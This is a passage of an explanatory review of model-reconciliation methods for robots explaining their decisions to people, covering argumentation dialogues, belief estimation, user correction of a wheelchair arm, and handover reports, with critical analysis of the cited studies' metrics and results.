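- If they have finished, they are not working there.
- The foreman signed the job off this morning.
- If he signed it off, the builders have finished.

The supervisor has four beliefs. She thinks that builders are working in the middle corridor and that, if they are, that corridor is not the best route. She also thinks that the foreman never works on Sundays and so cannot have signed anything off today if it is Sunday.

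She asks why the middle corridor is best, and the robot gives the day and the rubble as its reasons. She objects that builders are working there. The robot answers that they have finished, and when she asks how it knows, it cites the foreman's signature. She points out that the foreman doesn't work on Sundays, and that the robot told her it is Sunday. The robot has no counterargument, so it says it understands. She says the same, and the dialogue ends after nine moves.

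Vasileiou and colleagues measure her understanding by how similar her list is to the robot's. The overlap between two sets X and Y is

2 × |X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|),

and the score averages the overlap between the lists and the overlap between the basic facts that follow from them. The score starts at 0. After the dialogue, she adopts the robot's arguments and drops her own statements that conflict with them. Her list then has nine statements, including all seven of the robot's, and the two overlaps are 0.875 and 0.92. The score is their average, 0.90.

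A single explanation would tell her only the robot's first three statements and that no builders are working in the corridor. Vasileiou and colleagues give this a score of 0.50. By their own definition it should be about 0.56. The published figure seems to leave out one fact that follows from her new list, that the builders are not there. The dialogue still scores much higher, but this measure favours whichever method says more, and it counts agreement with the robot as understanding even when the robot is wrong. If the foreman did stay at home, the dialogue has replaced her correct belief about him with the robot's false one.

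### Does every finished dialogue succeed?

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every finished dialogue succeeds, meaning that the robot's decision follows from the person's updated list. This holds because the robot's arguments support its decision, the person adds them to her list, and any statements she has to delete are her own. In the worst case she adopts everything the robot said, which is enough for the decision to follow.

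The theorem therefore depends on the update rule, which makes the supervisor accept what the robot tells her. If she does not believe the robot about the foreman, the dialogue has the same nine moves and the same ending, but she still thinks that builders are in the corridor. The robot cannot tell the two outcomes apart, because she says that she understands in both.

Vasileiou and colleagues answer that the person should have no qualms about adopting the robot's statements, because her list describes what she thinks the robot knows. On this reading, she learns that the robot trusts a signature she thinks cannot exist, and she can go on doubting it. This is useful to know, but the robot learns nothing from her objection and still drives towards the builders.

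The proof also assumes that she continues until she has no questions or objections left. Real people can stop earlier, and Vasileiou and colleagues' own study shows what happens when they do.

### The study of a disconnected robot

Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people online, of whom 97 finished. Each participant read about Roomie, a new cleaning robot that would not connect to the internet. The app showed Roomie as connected, the cable was secure, and a flashing light by the internet port suggested that the port was in use. In fact, the app was out of date, the licence for the wired connection had expired, and the light meant that the battery was low.

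All participants asked why Roomie was disconnected. One group received a single explanation, computed by model reconciliation with an assumed human model that contained what participants had read in the introduction. The other group could choose from four follow-up questions, each an objection to what Roomie had said, and could continue or stop after each answer. Everyone then answered four multiple-choice questions about the causes, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated three statements about their satisfaction.

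| | People | Correct answers, out of 4 | Satisfaction, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| Dialogue | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| Dialogue, stopped after one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| Dialogue, asked more than one question | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The scores of the two main groups differed by a statistically significant amount. But each question had four possible answers, so guessing would give an average of 1 correct answer. The group with the single explanation did much worse than that, and at most 30% of its members can have answered any question correctly. This is probably because the introduction suggested wrong answers. For example, one option for the flashing light was that the port was in use.

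The study shows that the dialogue gave people information that the single explanation did not, but it can't show whether the conversation itself helped, because no group received all the same facts in one message. A model patch explanation might have done as well. The satisfaction scores have a similar problem, since one of the statements was that the participant would have liked to ask more questions, and only the dialogue group had been able to ask any.

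The 11 people who stopped after one question had finished their dialogues but scored little better than guessing, so a dialogue can end without much understanding. They chose to stop and may have been less interested to begin with, so the gap between them and the others does not measure the effect of asking more questions.

The participants also chose from objections that the researchers had written. They could not raise any other doubt, so the designer still had to guess what people might believe.

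In simulations, two programs argued with each other using random lists of 200 to 800,000 statements. With 200 statements, the dialogues took 9 to 21 moves and raised the similarity score by about 10 to 11.5%, compared with about 9% for a single explanation. The gap was usually wider for larger lists, although the single explanation raised the score more in two of the 64 settings. The longest dialogues averaged 556 moves, too many for a human listener, and took more than 14 minutes of computing.

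### Estimating beliefs during the argument

A robot can also build an assumed model of the person's beliefs from the conversation. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) proposed this for model reconciliation when the human model is unknown, and *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) tested a revised version on people.

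The robot starts by treating every combination of true and false facts, called a "world", as equally likely to be what the person believes. After each argument, from either side, it updates these probabilities. If the person gives the argument probability p, the worlds in which the argument holds get a total probability of p, and the others get 1 − p. Within each group, the worlds keep their relative probabilities.

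The worked example has three corridors, each either clear or blocked, which gives eight possible worlds. Suppose the robot argues that the short corridor is blocked and the middle one is clear, and the supervisor's confidence in this corresponds to a p of 0.67. The two worlds that fit get a probability of 0.335 each, and the other six get 0.055 each. The supervisor then argues, with a p of 0.9, that the middle corridor is blocked and the long one is clear. The two worlds that fit rise to 0.45 each. The robot is now 91% sure that she thinks the middle corridor is blocked, as the original supervisor does.

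The same update makes the robot less accurate about whether she knows about the rubble in the short corridor. Before she objected, the robot gave a 78% chance that she knew. Afterwards it gives 53%, although she said nothing about that corridor. A robot that acted on this estimate might tell her something she already knows.

People's stated confidence may not match the probability they act on, so Tang and colleagues correct for this with two settings, which they fit to each person's earlier answers. One is the confidence the person would report for an even chance, and the other is how strongly she distorts probabilities on either side of it.

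In an experiment by Tang and colleagues, a program argued that a fictional venue was suitable for a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated the program's argument, picked one of three counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. The researchers used the earlier rounds to predict each person's next ranking. Their analysis covered 184 of the 200 people recruited.

They count a prediction as highly accurate if its rank correlation with the person's ranking is at least 0.75. With four items, the two rankings must be identical or differ by one swap of adjacent items. A random ranking without ties would meet this threshold one time in six.

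| Round | Full method | Same update without personal settings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5% | 32.6% |
| 3 | 39.1% | 35.3% |
| 4 | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 45.1% |

The method learned something about people, but in every round it failed to reach this level for more than half of them. The predicted ranking ran clearly against the real one (a correlation below −0.25) for about one person in five in round 2 and about one in seven in round 5. The personal settings brought a small, statistically significant improvement in rounds 2 to 4 but not in round 5. They made no significant difference to estimates of which arguments a person believed.

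Most of the burden falls on the person. A supervisor would probably rather hear a few facts she already knew than rate an argument, choose a reply and rank four views in every round. Each combination of settings took about 0.6 seconds to compute, so trying all 72 would take only about 43 seconds per person.

The set of possible beliefs can also be misspecified in this method. The worlds cover every combination of the facts in the shared vocabulary, so the robot can miss a belief only if it has no term for it. However, participants could rank only the four views that the researchers offered. Tang and colleagues have not yet used the estimates to choose explanations. They plan to use them to make arguments more persuasive, but a more persuasive argument does not necessarily make a person's beliefs more accurate.

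### Letting the person correct the robot

All these methods treat the robot's own model as correct. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* does not make that assumption. Its robot is a wheelchair with a robotic arm that helps people with severe motor impairments handle household objects. The user steers the arm with a joystick, and the robot offers actions it thinks are possible. When it doesn't offer an action she expects, she can ask why.

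The robot has no model of the user. It takes the action and the object from her question, using a language model, and searches its own knowledge in a fixed order:

1. If it doesn't know this kind of object at all, it tells her so. In one test, the object was a toy pineapple.
2. If it could carry out the action right now, it tells her that nothing is stopping it.
3. If it knows the object but can't see one at the moment, it tells her that.
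4. If the action has an unmet precondition, it names the condition. To pour into a mug, for example, it must first be holding a bottle. If it finds no such condition, it tells her that it has not learned the action.

The second step covers questions that don't come from a difference between the two models. If the corridor supervisor asked why the robot couldn't use the middle corridor, the robot would tell her that it could. None of the other methods starts from the possibility that neither model needs correcting.

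The user can then accept the answer or contradict it. If the robot has recorded a drawer as open and she replies that it is closed, the robot changes its record. If she insists that an object is there, a second program compares the camera image with her description and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the object based on her description and asks her to steer the arm towards it to mark its position. She cannot teach the robot a new kind of object or a new skill this way, because that often takes an expert.

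The researchers tested the system on 40 episodes in a simulated copy of the robot, using photographs from their laboratory and office. They ran each episode three times.

| Test | Episodes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining whether the robot could see an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet precondition | 11 | 78.8% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 16 | 78.1% |

A language model given the same photographs but not the robot's knowledge did considerably worse on all three tests. The researchers traced most of the failures on preconditions to odd names in the robot's records. For example, the records listed a kitchen cabinet by its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such names, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 92.4%.

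That improvement amounts to four or five of the 33 test answers, and the researchers wrote the dictionary after looking at the failures on the same episodes. Accuracy might drop again with new objects that have new names. The two graders agreed closely, but one was a member of the research team and the other was the language model that had written the answers.

In this test, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the explanation or suggestion the researchers expected. The test does not show whether a user would have understood the answer or whether it would have addressed what confused her. The researchers also ran the real robot through two sequences, but they played the users themselves and left a user study to future work.

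### Who gives way

A conversation can reveal that two models differ, but not which one is right. If the supervisor and the robot disagree about whether rubble blocks the middle corridor, for example, each method handles the disagreement by its own rules.

| Method | If the supervisor is wrong | If the robot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals and replies | She accepts the robot's correction | She accepts the robot's mistake |
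| Argument | She learns why the robot thinks the corridor is clear | She learns the robot's reasons, and it goes that way anyway |
| Correction by the person | The robot adopts her mistake | The robot adopts her correction |

Always deferring to the user makes some sense for a wheelchair arm, whose user is usually looking at the object, but less sense when the user is a supervisor in another room with an old map. The wheelchair system doesn't use the camera to check the user's claims about whether something is open or closed. In the corridor case, the robot could settle the question by going to look, provided the trip is short and safe.

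*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a language model to determine whether the robot or the person is missing a fact. The robot also speaks up when the person does something it didn't expect, without waiting for her to complain. After each correction, she restates it in her own words, which gives the robot some evidence that her mental model has changed, whereas the other methods assume that it has.

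But the robot can only be surprised by her actions if it has already predicted what she will do, so this method still needs an assumed model, which it then repairs. The paper describes an experiment about preparing a dinner party but reports no results. In the experiment's design, both sides start with true but incomplete information, so the language model would never have to choose between conflicting claims from two people, or from a person and a robot.

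Talking also has to be worth the time it takes. Stating every fact in the robot's model takes one message per fact. Exchanging proposals takes two messages to start and two more for each mistake, if every reply exposes one mistake. With three corridors and one mistake, stating everything takes three messages and exchanging proposals takes four. With forty corridors and one mistake, stating everything takes forty messages and exchanging proposals still takes four. Exchanging proposals is clearly better in a large building, but only if the supervisor speaks up, and she may not if she is busy or doesn't realise that anything is wrong.

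### When there is nobody to ask

Sometimes the listener is not there to reply, as when a worker going off shift leaves a report for whoever comes next. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes such reports by combining the computer's logs with the worker's own account. The system doesn't estimate what the next worker knows. One version puts first the facts that would take a newcomer the most effort to find out again, which in a building might include the state of a distant corridor. The system also records the source of each fact and any conflicts between the logs and the worker's account.

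Bishop and colleagues tested this method on 13 partly finished tasks in a controlled setting. Reports based on both accounts saved a hypothetical reader more searching than reports based on either one alone. A language model given the same material saved about as much but passed on considerably more false information. All these results are estimates, since nobody took over a task using the reports. A robot that ranks facts this way will still repeat things that some readers know. It will also miss a reader's false belief about something easy to check, because the ranking assumes she would check it.
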